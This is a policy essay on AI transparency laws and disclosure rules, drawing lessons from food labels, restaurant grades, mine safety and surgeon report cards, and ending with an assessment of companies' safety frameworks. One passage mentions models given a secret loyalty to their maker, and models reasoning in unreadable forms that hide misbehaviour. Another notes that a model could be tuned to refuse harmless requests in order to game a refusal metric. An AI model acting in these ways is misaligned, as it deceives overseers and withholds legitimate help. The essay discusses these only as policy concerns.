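Two episodes in 2025 bear more directly on safety. On 25 March, Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, free for anyone to use without publishing any account of its safety tests. Google's head of product for Gemini explained that the release was "experimental", according to the timeline in *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to pause AI development. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) reported that critics accused Google of breaking its 2023 promise to the White House.

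Google published a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks after releasing the model. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro model card published* quotes an AI governance expert who called the card "meager" and "worrisome". Google appears to have provided a longer report only in late June. In August, a group of British lawmakers accused the company of a breach of trust and asked it to define clearly when a model counts as deployed, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025).

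OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card. The company said the model was "not a frontier model", because its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini did better on many benchmarks.

Whether Google broke its word is debatable because, as Transformer acknowledges, the 2023 promise did not clearly require a report on the day of release. That ambiguity is a good reason to doubt voluntary promises. Google decided what counted as a release, OpenAI decided what counted as a frontier model, and each chose a definition that excused it from publishing.

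California has since removed some of that freedom. Its law sets a deadline for the report and defines "frontier" by the amount of computing used to train a model, so a large developer that repeated Google's delay with a frontier model could face a fine. But OpenAI's excuse might still work. Developers can keep their computing totals secret, so the public could not check a claim that a model fell below the threshold.

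Disclosure can also fail after a company has published. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions of companies' safety frameworks and compared each change with the company's own account of it. For 64 per cent of the significant changes, a reader of the company's account would not have learned which way the commitment had changed. For 30 per cent, the account did not mention the change even in general terms. Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment, and readers of the companies' accounts would have missed 70 per cent of the weakenings, compared with 52 per cent of the strengthenings.

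These figures are somewhat uncertain because a language model did the first round of classification and the checks on its reliability, and only the author reviewed the results by hand. The companies also differ widely. Anthropic has published a marked-up copy with every revision of its main safety framework since version 2.2, while xAI has explained none of its four revisions. California requires a company to justify a significant change to its framework but not to list what changed, so a company could comply and still leave readers to find the differences themselves.

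### Telling the government alone is not enough

Suppose the law sent every important document to a government office and none to the public. Officials could demand material that no company would publish, and a government could let them block a release. The first objection to relying on them is about who would explain the material.

The AI Futures Project argues that when officials must decide, for example, whether a new type of model is safe to build, the only experts who know the latest systems work for the companies that would lose money if officials said no. Rival companies could review each other's work, and each has good reason to report a competitor's recklessness, but all of them would rather avoid rules that bind the whole industry.

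The pool of independent experts is small. Ziosi and a dozen others wrote Carnegie's 2026 guide to implementing SB 53. One of them has since joined the California emergency office that receives the companies' reports, and another has joined Anthropic. Dean Ball, who advised on the guide, has joined OpenAI. None of this is improper, but it shows how a regulator could end up hearing mostly from people with ties to the industry.

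Cotra sees three benefits in publishing evidence, most of which would be lost if companies reported it confidentially. First, companies would learn from each other. Law and rivalry make it hard for them to share details in private. Researchers already read competitors' system cards for ideas, but the cards rarely include enough detail to copy a method and test it. Second, scientists outside the industry could join the argument about safety standards. They would suffer in a catastrophe but don't stand to gain much from faster progress. Third, the public could judge the evaluators. If evaluators publish only their verdicts, a company can hire a friendly one and few people will notice.

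Cotra's first benefit requires only that companies share information with each other, but she says people have tried doing this privately and found it very difficult. The other two benefits need a wider audience, although not necessarily the whole public. A government could give several hundred outside scientists access to confidential evidence and get much of the same criticism.

The AI Futures Project answers that somebody must choose the scientists, and it worries about governments as well as companies. Whoever trains a model could give it a secret loyalty, a hidden tendency to serve its maker or a political faction while behaving normally for everyone else. If only government auditors can see the training records, a government that shares the loyalty has no reason to expose it. Similarly, when a company complains that officials are persecuting it, the public and the courts need the evidence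 to tell whether the regulator is abusing its power or the company is dodging a fair rule.

The project also expects openness to weaken the race between companies. Its example is a model that reasons in a form people can't read, which would make misbehaviour harder to spot. Any company may research such designs for fear that a rival will do it first. If all companies could see each other's research, a company would know that its rivals weren't trying, and it would gain little by going first because they could copy the result at once. Under confidential audits, companies would still be tempted to go first, and one with a promising design would have a reason to persuade officials that it is harmless.

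This point about racing applies only to total research transparency, because a company that publishes only system cards and safety frameworks keeps its algorithms to itself. Even under total transparency, companies could compete over computing power and the training data that the plan keeps closed. The point also depends on foreign rivals being just as open, so it supports seeking an international agreement but gives one country only a weak reason to act alone.

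A reader commenting on Transformer's article complained that "we need transparency" is becoming a mantra. The reader asked how companies could share tests of dangerous abilities without leaking them to hostile states, and which kinds of audit work under security constraints. A confidential channel is probably better than publication for the most sensitive material, and even the most radical proposal keeps some things closed. The case for public disclosure is most convincing for evidence about whether companies and regulators are doing their jobs, since neither can be trusted to publish their own failures.

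### Disclosure costs less and goes wrong less badly

Governments that want to regulate AI face an "evidence dilemma". *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) takes the term from an international report that 96 experts produced under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. A government that acts early may impose useless or unnecessary measures, but one that waits for strong evidence may act too late, especially if AI abilities jump suddenly. Disclosure rules partly solve this problem because they let a government act early and gather some of the missing evidence.

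Bommasani and colleagues call their approach "trust but verify". Under it, the state trusts developers to know their own models best, and requires them to publish what they know about the risks and how they manage them. It also makes sure that others can check those claims. Outside evaluators test the models, the law protects whistleblowers and independent researchers from retaliation, and a reporting system collects cases of harm after release. SB 53 implements the trust part more fully than the verification part, since it requires no independent audit.

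A mistaken disclosure rule should also do less harm than a mistaken safety rule. If a legislature demands a useless report, company staff waste some weeks writing it. If it demands a particular safety test that then goes out of date, companies could pass the test while missing the real danger, or have to give up a safer method that legislators did not foresee. This reasoning applies to reports and summaries, but not to total research transparency, because nobody could make the published research secret again.

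The California report's historical cases support early disclosure, though less neatly than it suggests. Tobacco companies confirmed in their own research that smoking was harmful while paying for public statements that stressed doubt. By the late 1960s oil companies had commissioned research that linked carbon dioxide to rising temperatures, and Exxon's own projections later proved fairly accurate, but the industry emphasised uncertainty in public. Bommasani and colleagues argue that a firm may both know the most about a danger and have the most to lose by admitting it, though they are careful not to accuse AI companies of having the same motives as the tobacco and oil companies.

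But scientists had published strong evidence that smoking was harmful in the 1950s, and the American government formally linked it to lung cancer in 1964. The first federal rule, in 1966, required only a mild one-line warning on the packet, and the big legal settlement did not come until 1998. The companies' secrecy probably lengthened the delay, but making the facts public did not end it. The report itself calls transparency necessary but not sufficient.

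The successful policies in the report also count against the premise, because seat belt requirements and building codes are design rules. American regulators required seat belts in new cars from 1968, after nearly a decade of debate, and the report cites an official estimate of more than 8,900 lives saved each year. Building codes specify even the height of a stair, and they haven't stopped people from building houses. The usual reply is that these rules followed years of trial and error with simple, stable objects, and that AI safety has no comparable standards yet. That seems right today, but it is an argument about timing that gets weaker as evidence accumulates.

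The report's history of the early internet suggests that a government can also wait too long. Researchers were warning about poor security in the 1970s. In 1988 a student's runaway program, the Morris worm, got into 5 to 10 per cent of all connected machines within a day, but by then the insecure design was hard to change. Disclosure would have helped only if someone had acted on it while the design was still easy to change. So disclosure is the less harmful mistake only if a government is ready to go further once it has the evidence.

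### Someone will use what companies disclose

A smoker can respond to a warning by quitting, but nobody can opt out of AI's effects on a whole society, as Bommasani and colleagues point out. An ordinary reader can therefore do very little with information about catastrophic risk, and hardly anyone will read a 200-page system card. So the premise depends on a small number of specialists, such as researchers, journalists, rival engineers, lawyers and regulators, who read the documents and challenge the company when something is wrong.

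Some outsiders do scrutinize what companies disclose. Zhu found the quiet changes to safety frameworks only because companies had published successive versions, and the British lawmakers could complain about a missing report only because Google had promised one. It is less clear how often this scrutiny changes what a company does. Google published its model card a week after Fortune reported the criticism, but it may have planned to do so anyway. Other industries, where disclosure rules have sometimes worked and sometimes failed, provide better evidence on this than the short history of AI.

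### Political objections

The best-known opponents are investors in start-ups. In *AI Model Facts*, an essay for the venture capital firm a16z, Perault calls transparency a laudable goal but argues that most proposed rules would give users little and burden small firms heavily. A law that punishes inaccurate disclosures forces a company to check every statement, and a large platform can assign thousands of lawyers to this while a start-up may not have one. The burden grows if fifty states each set different requirements, and he expects AI markets to become more concentrated as a result. He also thinks many of the proposed rules would violate the constitutional protection of free speech.

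He proposes instead a short fact sheet for each base model. It could give the release date, the training data's cutoff date, the supported languages, the company's headquarters location, a link to the terms of service and perhaps results on standard benchmarks. Firms that adapt someone else's model would not have to produce one, because they may not know how the original developer trained it.

Perault's worry about small firms is reasonable for broad rules, such as a duty on every developer to document its training data. It is a much weaker objection to the present state laws, which put their heaviest duties on large developers and exempt anyone below the computing threshold. Like California's transparency report, the fact sheet would give a model's release date and languages. It would help customers choose between products, but it would not help anyone judge whether a model could assist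 in making a weapon.

Other critics suspect the motives of companies that support disclosure. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of spreading fear in pursuit of "regulatory capture", in which an industry steers the rules meant to control it. Some facts fit this suspicion. SB 53 mostly requires what the leading companies already did, and OpenAI wants a federal law that would stop states from requiring more.

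However, the revenue threshold puts the main burden on the leading companies, so the rules seem unlikely to be an attempt to crush start-ups. Capture is more plausible in what the rules leave out. The policy researcher Peter Wildeford, quoted in Transformer, complains that the companies assess their own work. If large companies have shaped these laws to suit themselves, the remedy would be outside checks and stricter duties, which Sacks did not want either.

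The Trump administration mainly objects to compulsion. It regards state mandates as a patchwork that slows American companies competing with China, and an executive order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The administration has accepted voluntary disclosure, as its June standard and the September accord show. A promise and a law may produce similar documents from companies that keep their word, but the difference matters when publishing becomes inconvenient, as it apparently did for Google and OpenAI in the spring of 2025.

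The last group of critics thinks that disclosure does too little. A company could publish an honest warning that its new model might help a novice build a biological weapon, then sell the model the next day. Worse, politicians who have passed a transparency law can claim to have dealt with the problem, which makes real limits less likely. California's experience gives this view some support, since the state settled for requiring published plans after the stronger SB 1047 failed. But a transparency law did not cause that bill to fail, and Illinois has since added compulsory audits to California's approach, so the weaker law has not stopped other states from going further.

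Many people who want binding limits also want disclosure. PauseAI campaigned over the late Gemini report partly because it thought holding Google to its promise would make future regulation easier to pass. Cotra wants shared safety standards that governments enforce across the industry and borders. She doubts anyone could write good ones yet, because companies and outsiders don't share even a basic understanding of the present risk, so she thinks published evidence has to come first.

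Whether it is safe to gather evidence first and set standards later depends on how much time there is. Cotra notes that a number of researchers and industry leaders now think the danger is urgent enough that AI development should slow down soon. If they are right, evidence may accumulate too slowly for standards to be set in time. She wants the companies to slow down voluntarily in the meantime, as much as is needed for safety, but none of the disclosure laws requires them to.

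## When disclosed information is useful

Governments have made companies publish facts about themselves since at least the 1930s, so there is a long record of who reads such disclosures and what changes afterwards. Food makers print nutrition labels, carmakers post safety ratings on new cars, and companies that sell shares to the public publish accounts. Some disclosure rules changed how companies behaved, others produced documents that hardly anyone used, and at least one probably left sick people worse off.

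Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil examined eighteen disclosure rules for their 2007 book *Full Disclosure*. They call the method targeted transparency, a duty to publish specified facts in a set form so that particular people can act on them. For such a rule to work, users must notice and understand the facts, then change what they do, for example by buying something else. The company must then see that it is losing customers, or fear that it will, and fix the problem. If any of these steps fails, the rule achieves little, however accurate the facts are.

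### Where the chain breaks

The information companies disclose may be wrong. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses American food labels as a warning, because campaigners often ask for a "nutrition label" for AI. When the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tested random samples in 1994, it found that 48 per cent of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. Federal agencies have since stopped random sampling, and the FDA won only two court injunctions over misleading labels between 1998 and 2008.

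People may also fail to absorb accurate information. Federal home loans in the United States involve fifty disclosure forms, far more than most borrowers can take in, and privacy policies have the same problem. Even people who understand a disclosure may be unable to act on it. In *Disclosure Dilemmas*, an essay on the promises AI companies made to the White House in July 2023, Graham points out that busy shoppers may have no real alternative, or no time to look for one.

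The last step can also go wrong in unexpected ways. After American law began to require labels for sesame, an allergen, companies added sesame to more foods and listed it, because this carried less risk of a penalty than trying to keep every trace out. The labels were accurate, but people with the allergy had fewer things to eat.

Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, both law professors, think disclosure rules usually fail. They argue that lawmakers choose disclosure because it looks cheap and offends few people, but that it requires too much of readers. Someone who buys a house, chooses a medical treatment and signs a phone contract gets a pile of documents for each. Nobody could study them all, even if every one were well written, and many people would rather take advice from someone they trust than become experts. Simpler forms help only a little, because the decisions are complicated.

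This objection is hard to answer where disclosures are meant for ordinary consumers. It is much weaker against system cards and safety frameworks, whose main readers are specialists. Graham responds that disclosure systems can take years or decades to succeed. The American securities laws of 1933 and 1934 did not at first require companies to report in a standard way, and they left out railroads and banks. Accountants, auditors and rating agencies gradually acquired a stake in the system, and Congress strengthened it after successive crises. If AI disclosure develops the same way, today's system cards are weak evidence of what it could eventually achieve. But a system that improves after each crisis is poorly suited to risks where the first crisis could be a catastrophe.

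### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

For years even Ben-Shahar and Schneider allowed one exception, the hygiene grades that restaurants in Los Angeles County show in their windows. Fung, Graham and Weil treated the same grades as their model case. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera film of dirty kitchens. A month later the county's supervisors voted for grade cards, and the rule took effect on 16 January 1998. Inspectors had long scored restaurants, but restaurants had not had to show customers the results.

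The economists Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), combined every county inspection from 1996 to 1998 with the quarterly revenue of 13,544 restaurants and with hospital admissions across California. Before the grade cards were introduced, a restaurant's hygiene score made no difference to its revenue. Afterwards, restaurants with an A took in about 5 per cent more than those with a B. The cards also raised inspection scores by about 5 per cent. According to the Transparency Policy Project, a research group, the share of restaurants with an A rose from 58 per cent when the programme began to 83 per cent by 2003.

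Higher scores could mean cleaner kitchens or more generous inspectors. Jin and Leslie used the hospital records to tell these apart, since generous marking would not reduce food poisoning. They found that the cards cut admissions for food-related illness by 20 per cent. Nearly thirty jurisdictions, from New York City to South Korea, later adopted grades. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials or commentators had cited the hospital result in 61 per cent of the adoption debates it identified.

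Ho and colleagues wanted to build on Jin and Leslie's result for their own trial in Seattle, but overturned it. Jin and Leslie's hospital data covered 1995 to 1999. Ho and colleagues extended the series to 1983–2009 and found that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the south of the state, peaking in 1994. Admissions in Los Angeles were already falling steeply before any restaurant put up a card.

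The original method was meant to rule out such coincidences. In outline, it calculates:

effect of grades = (change in food-related admissions in Los Angeles − change in the rest of California) − (the same difference for other digestive illnesses)

The second bracket should remove anything that affected all stomach complaints in Los Angeles, such as a change in hospital policy. But the regression Jin and Leslie ran assumed that food-related and other digestive admissions followed the same trend in the rest of the state. Food-related admissions there were falling while the others rose, so the estimated effect of the cards included part of a general decline. The effect disappears when the regression includes a term for that difference and uses the rest of Southern California as the comparison.

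Ho and colleagues ran a placebo test by applying the original method to the other Southern California counties, none of which had changed its grading rules. *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness* (Handan-Nader and Ho, 2019) reports an estimated drop in illness of roughly a quarter both in Los Angeles and in those counties, which suggests that grading did not cause the drop in Los Angeles.

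In their reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) stand by the decline they found relative to the rest of California but accept that it is insignificant relative to the rest of Southern California. They suggest that the Los Angeles rule may have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. Handan-Nader and Ho find this implausible, and they seem to be right. Southern California covers more than 55,000 square miles, and the other counties improved as much and as quickly as Los Angeles, where inspectors still had over 20,000 restaurants to visit. Investigators also traced much of the outbreak to a single egg ranch, whose eggs then had to be pasteurised, which would have made food safer across the region.

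This leaves a smaller success, since nobody in this exchange disputed that diners began to favour restaurants with better grades, or that scores rose. But the hospital figures were Jin and Leslie's main evidence that scores rose because kitchens got cleaner, so it is again possible that inspectors just became more generous. More encouragingly, Food Safety Magazine reports that between 2016 and 2018, American jurisdictions that displayed graded results in restaurants had fewer reported outbreaks. Those jurisdictions may also spend more on inspection, though, so this does not show that the grades were responsible.

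### Mines, gas wells and heart surgeons

A 2010 American law required mine owners that report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, to include their safety records in their financial reports. The mine safety regulator already published the same records online, so the law revealed nothing new. Hans Christensen and co-authors (2017) compared these owners' mines with mines whose owners do not report to the SEC. Safety citations and injuries fell by a little over a tenth, and output per worker fell slightly. Share prices and investment funds' holdings suggested that investors had started to pay attention to the records once they appeared in financial reports.

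Pietro Bonetti, Christian Leuz and Giovanna Michelon studied rules that several American states introduced in the early 2010s, which made oil and gas companies disclose the chemicals they pump underground to fracture rock. They measured certain salts in rivers and streams that are a sign of pollution from this kind of drilling, and found that water quality improved after the rules came in. Companies also had fewer spills and used fewer hazardous chemicals. Households can't switch to a different river, but the researchers found that disclosure increased public pressure and helped local campaigns. Disclosure by AI companies would probably work more like this than like the restaurant window, since the people at risk from a dangerous model may not be its customers.

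In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania published report cards showing death rates for heart surgery patients, by hospital and by surgeon. David Dranove and co-authors (2003) studied the effects using national records of elderly patients. They found that patients and hospitals were better matched, but that surgeons and hospitals also had a reason to avoid the sickest patients, who were more likely to die and raise the published death rates. The net result was higher spending and worse health, especially for the sickest patients, at least in the short run.

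The four cases differ mainly in how a company could improve its published record. A restaurant could clean its kitchen and a mine could fix its roof supports, and government inspectors judged whether they had. But a surgeon could improve a death rate by turning patients away. Phillip Leslie warned of this problem in a 2005 interview with the Stanford Graduate School of Business. He said that if American health insurers were graded, they might aim for the best grade even if the criteria were not ideal. Customers would also want different things, such as low cost or high quality, so a single grade would not mean the same to all of them.

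Timing and placement mattered too. Diners saw the grade at the door, in the same format on every window, with another restaurant nearby. Investors got the mine records in a document they already read. By contrast, Ho and colleagues cite a study of nursing home report cards, which found that the cards led patients to choose better homes, but only to a "minimal" extent.

### A test for AI disclosures

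These cases suggest that supporters of a proposed AI disclosure should be able to say who would read it, what those readers would decide differently, and why the company would care. They should also be able to explain why actually improving would be the company's easiest way to look better.

Suppose a law required every developer to publish the percentage of harmful requests that its model refuses. Business customers could compare the numbers, and companies would care about losing sales. But a company could raise its score by making the model refuse harmless questions too, or by choosing easy test requests. The rule would pass the first three parts and fail the last, much as the surgeons' report cards did. It would be much harder to game if it also required companies to publish how often their models refuse harmless requests, and if the companies did not choose the test set.

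The test should not determine everything a company discloses, because it would exclude some facts that later prove useful. For example, no legislator seems to have anticipated Zhu's comparison of old safety frameworks. The test is better for choosing which facts should have a fixed format, a deadline and a penalty.

### Who could use facts about AI companies

| Audience | What they could do | What they would need | Main obstacle |
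|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators | Investigate, fine, demand more | Comparable facts that they can check | Too few technical staff |
| Independent researchers | Repeat tests and dispute conclusions | Test tasks, transcripts, raw results | The company chooses what to release |
| Business customers | Choose a supplier, negotiate a contract | Known limits, failure rates, handling of their data | Few suppliers of the best models |
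| Investors | Sell shares, question the board | Revenue, usage, legal exposure, serious failures | Private companies report little |
| Journalists | Compare promises with conduct | Dated documents and earlier versions | Time and technical knowledge |
| Rival companies | Copy good methods, challenge false claims | Methods in detail | Reluctance to expose faults they share |
| Users | Decide when to trust an answer | Sources, limits, privacy terms | System cards rarely reach them |

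Rivals are an underrated audience for disclosures because they have the expertise and the motive to spot a false claim. American law lets a company sue a competitor over deceptive representations. In 2014 the Supreme Court allowed the juice maker POM Wonderful to sue Coca-Cola over the label on a drink that contained very little pomegranate juice. An AI company that published detailed test methods would face the same kind of scrutiny, though a rival with the same weakness would probably keep quiet.

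Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, asked three of these groups what they want. They surveyed 400 people between October 2025 and April 2026: 250 who use generative AI, 94 who develop it or build products with it, and 56 who work on AI policy or advise on it. When using AI tools, all three groups cared most about being able to trust the output and protecting personal data.

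The groups differed in how much information they thought they already had. The researchers listed thirteen features, including sources for answers, information about training data and independent audits. For each feature, they converted people's importance ratings to a scale from 0 to 100 and subtracted the percentage who said their AI tool provided it. The average gap was 35 points for users, 22 for policymakers and 17 for builders. The biggest gap for users, 55 points, was for an indication of how confident the system is in its answer.

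Only 29 per cent of users knew of or had used system cards, compared with 73 per cent of builders and 68 per cent of policymakers. Users who knew about them also found them less useful than builders did. This fits Ben-Shahar and Schneider's argument, but it supports writing system cards for specialists rather than abolishing them. Smith and colleagues warn against using their finding to justify less documentation, and suggest presenting the same information to ordinary people in a more accessible form.

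The information people want also depends on their task. When users imagined asking a simple, low-stakes question, 12 per cent chose a statement of the system's limits as one of their three most useful features, compared with 44 per cent for a health question. Among builders, the share who picked at least one item about the system itself, such as audits, training data or benchmark results, rose from 56 per cent when judging one answer to 77 per cent when choosing between models. Policymakers rated training data, audits and reports on social impact more highly than the other groups did.

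Smith and colleagues read the gaps as a sign that builders have had the most power over which kinds of transparency exist. A simpler explanation, which they also mention, is that builders know where to look. The survey measures what people believe is available, and 121 of the 400 respondents could not say whether independent audits were available. The researchers recruited many of the policymakers through their own contacts. None of the thirteen features specifically covers weapons or loss of control, so the survey is better evidence about everyday use than about the risks that the state laws cover.

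Shen and colleagues want disclosure rules to be designed for journalists, academics and nonprofit groups who can explain the documents to everyone else. Explaining them is easier when every company reports in the same form. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues trace how transparency reporting developed in social media in *Foundation Model Transparency Reports*. Google published the first report on government takedown requests in 2010, and by 2021, 88 technology companies had published similar reports. But each company chose what to count and how, so outsiders could not compare the reports. New voluntary reporting then fell sharply.

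The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to report specified information. In the first round of reports, X had to disclose how many of its content moderators worked in each language. It had over 2,000 whose main language was English and at most two for each of several others, including Polish, Dutch and Italian. Such figures are hard to spin, and a Polish newspaper could use them to question how well X moderates posts in Polish. Nobody asks AI companies for equivalent figures, such as how many staff test each model for dangerous behaviour.

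### What a reasonable investor would want to know

American securities law uses a test called materiality to determine which facts companies must disclose. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. When an event is uncertain, courts weigh its probability against its size. For example, a one-in-fifty chance of a lawsuit that costs a company 10 billion dollars is an expected loss of 200 million, which could be important to shareholders of a small company but hardly matter to those of a very large one.

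*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes applying this test to AI. The proposal is based on a 2023 rule that requires listed companies to announce a material cyberattack within four business days, on a form called an 8-K, and to describe in their annual reports how they manage such risks. Companies would announce material AI failures in the same way, such as a model that misprices loans or an outage that interrupts a service. In their annual reports, they would state who oversees AI, what the main risks are, and which outside models, chips and cloud suppliers the business depends on.

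They also want the SEC to tell companies which figures to monitor for signs of a material event. These include daily and monthly users, time spent on the product, sales conversions, and how often users receive harmful output or bypass a model's safeguards. A sudden change would require the company's lawyers to consider a report, but would not automatically trigger one.

Current filings contain little of this. The researchers collected 7,856 8-K filings about AI from 1,741 companies between November 2022 and September 2025. A language model classified two thirds of the readable ones as positive in tone. Most filings concerned deals and other commercial news, and hardly any dealt with safety. The biggest firms submitted few of these filings, with 14 from Amazon and 9 from Google in almost three years.

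Companies must file these reports only if they have registered with the SEC, and OpenAI and Anthropic were both private when the proposal appeared. A 2012 law raised the number of shareholders at which a company must register from 500 to 2,000, and excluded employees paid in shares from the count. Strauss and colleagues would reverse those changes and cap how much a company can raise privately before it must report.

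Business facts of this kind would be useful not only to investors. Fifty reports of dangerous medical advice suggest a much more common problem if a chatbot has a million users than if it has a billion. Revenue also determines which companies owe the main duties under the state laws, and the public cannot easily tell whether a private company near the threshold has crossed it.

Two of the researchers go further in *AI Isn't a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2025), saying that corporate filings should cover the ordinary commercial risks of AI but not the fear of a runaway superintelligence. This is a reasonable view of what filings are for, but it also shows why materiality cannot replace the safety laws. Materiality measures harm to shareholders, who can lose no more than they invested. If a company worth one trillion dollars caused ten trillion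 dollars of damage, its owners would bear at most a tenth of it. The larger a disaster is relative to the company, the more the harm to the public exceeds the harm to investors.

For smaller harms, the interests of shareholders and the public often coincide. Lawsuits turn injuries to the public into costs for shareholders, and a court has allowed one against Character.AI and Google over a teenager's suicide to proceed. Materiality also has a practical advantage because courts, auditors and company lawyers have decades of experience with it. There is not yet a comparable group of professionals for judging safety frameworks.

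### Training data as a test case

California and the EU both make companies describe the data they train models on, so we can check the chain against real AI rules. California's Assembly Bill 2013 took effect in January 2026 and covers generative AI developers of any size. They must post a high-level summary on their websites that says where the data came from, what each source was for, roughly how many data points there were, and how the developer cleaned them. The summary must also say whether the data include copyrighted or personal material, whether the developer bought or licensed any of it, and whether any of it was synthetic (computer-generated).

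The bill became vaguer as it moved through the legislature. Shen and colleagues found that an early version required "a description" of the data, which became "a high-level summary" after industry objections, and that general ranges replaced exact counts. One committee had argued that Californians could not make informed purchases without knowing what data went into a product.

The European Commission published a template for its training data summary in July 2025. Every provider of a general-purpose model fills in the same form and posts it on its website. The form covers the types of data used. For material collected from the web, large providers also list the top tenth of internet domains by amount of content. This should be more useful than California's free-form summary, because publishers can look for their own sites and researchers can compare companies. But the owner of a site outside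 the top tenth learns nothing from the list, even if the company copied the whole site.

Shen and colleagues examined what companies had posted under the California law by January 2026. OpenAI's short document listed public data, data from partners, information from users and staff, and synthetic data. Google issued one brief statement for all its generative AI services, from Search to YouTube, and admitted that its data might include copyrighted and personal material. Anthropic gave the most detail and tried to cover every required item. xAI sued to block the law. The researchers judged that none of the documents was specific enough to protect anyone's copyright or personal data.

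They explain this through three fallacies, each matching a point where the chain breaks. The first is a gap between a rule's purpose and what it makes companies publish. For example, a statement that the training data "may include" copyrighted work does not tell a novelist whether the company trained on her book. She needs what Shen and colleagues call membership access, a way to submit a document and get a yes or no. No current law requires it.

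The second gap is enforcement. California's law names no enforcement agency and does not provide for audits. The state attorney general would probably have to use a general law on unfair competition, with penalties of up to 2,500 dollars per violation, a tiny fraction of what the EU can impose. Private plaintiffs would have to show that the missing disclosure, not the copying itself, cost them money. A developer that lists the books it used also gives evidence to authors who might sue for far more, so it is safer for the developer to be vague.

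Outsiders cannot easily tell when a company has misstated what its model was trained on. A model may have memorised a passage and never reproduce it, so a failure to extract the text does little to show that it was not in the training data. Models can also sometimes complete a passage word for word without having trained on it. Checking a company's summary therefore usually requires the data, and regulators have few people who could examine it.

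The third gap is impact. Most developers train on as much of the internet as they can get, so a customer who objects has nowhere else to go, unlike the diner in the restaurant case, who could walk next door. The pressure would have to come from a legislature or a court. If judges decide that training on copyrighted work is lawful, even perfect disclosure would give authors little to act on.

Shen and colleagues recommend that each rule have one clear goal, use a common format and provide information that outside experts can analyse. For copyright, the goal would be to let owners find out whether a company used their work, which suggests a search tool would be more useful than a longer summary. But a search for exact phrases would miss translations and paraphrases, and someone would still have to check that the tool searches everything the company used.

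## Disclosing safety plans, test results and risk judgements

Checking a company's safety documents is harder than checking whether its training data includes a particular novel, because safety documents mix several kinds of claim. A company can promise to act in a certain way, specify how it intends a model to behave, report a test result, or judge how large the overall risk is. One system card may contain all four, and the company can be precise about one and vague about the rest.

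| Kind of claim | Example | What an outsider can check | What an outsider cannot check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | "We will not release a model above this danger threshold until we have added safeguards" | Whether the wording is precise, whether it has changed, and sometimes whether the company kept it | Whether the company kept a vague promise, or one about work that outsiders cannot see |
| Specification | A published set of principles for the model to follow | Whether the released model behaves as described | What the company really trained it to do |
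| Test result | "The model solved 12 of 40 hacking tasks" | Whether the method supports the conclusion and, if the tasks are public, whether the score is repeatable | Whether the model could have done better |
| Risk judgement | "The risk of losing control of this model is very low" | Whether the published evidence supports the conclusion | Evidence that the company removed or never collected |

### What safety frameworks promise

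In most safety frameworks, the company commits to certain safeguards if tests show that a model has a dangerous ability. Twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) finds that all twelve describe safeguards for released models, and eleven cover the security of model weights. But only nine define thresholds for dangerous abilities, eight say when the company would halt development, and seven commit to tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities.

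The thresholds leave a lot to each company's judgement, and nobody outside the companies could say exactly where any of them falls. A model meets OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk if, compared with the tools available in 2021, it gives "meaningful" help to someone with basic relevant training in creating a known threat. Anthropic's equivalent, in its May 2025 policy, applies to a model that can "significantly help" people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain biological or chemical weapons and use them. Google DeepMind's refers to additional expected harm "at severe scale".

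*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same twelve documents against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored zero on a criterion it did not mention, 10 per cent for a bare mention, and up to 100 per cent for full and detailed treatment. Firm wording ("we will") scored higher than discretionary wording ("we may consider"). The table shows the results for five of the leading developers and the median for all twelve. The last row shows what a company would score if it matched the best of its peers on every criterion.

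| | Overall | Finding risks | Analysing risks | Reducing risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| Median of twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best of peers | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

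The scores are low partly because the benchmark draws on aviation and nuclear power, which had decades to develop their methods. Stelling and colleagues call it aspirational. The "best of peers" row is a fairer comparison, since it contains only commitments that some AI company has already published. Its score is highest for governance, where companies could copy risk officers, internal audits and board committees from banks, yet seven of the twelve frameworks do not mention internal audit. The imaginary company in that row scores only 39 per cent for analysing risks, probably because there are no good methods to copy yet.

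Every company scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would accept. None described a process for discovering kinds of danger it had not already listed. Most frameworks use phrases like "as appropriate" for drastic steps such as pausing development, and it is often unclear who would decide. Some companies measure their risk relative to their competitors, so standards could slip across the industry without any company breaking a promise.

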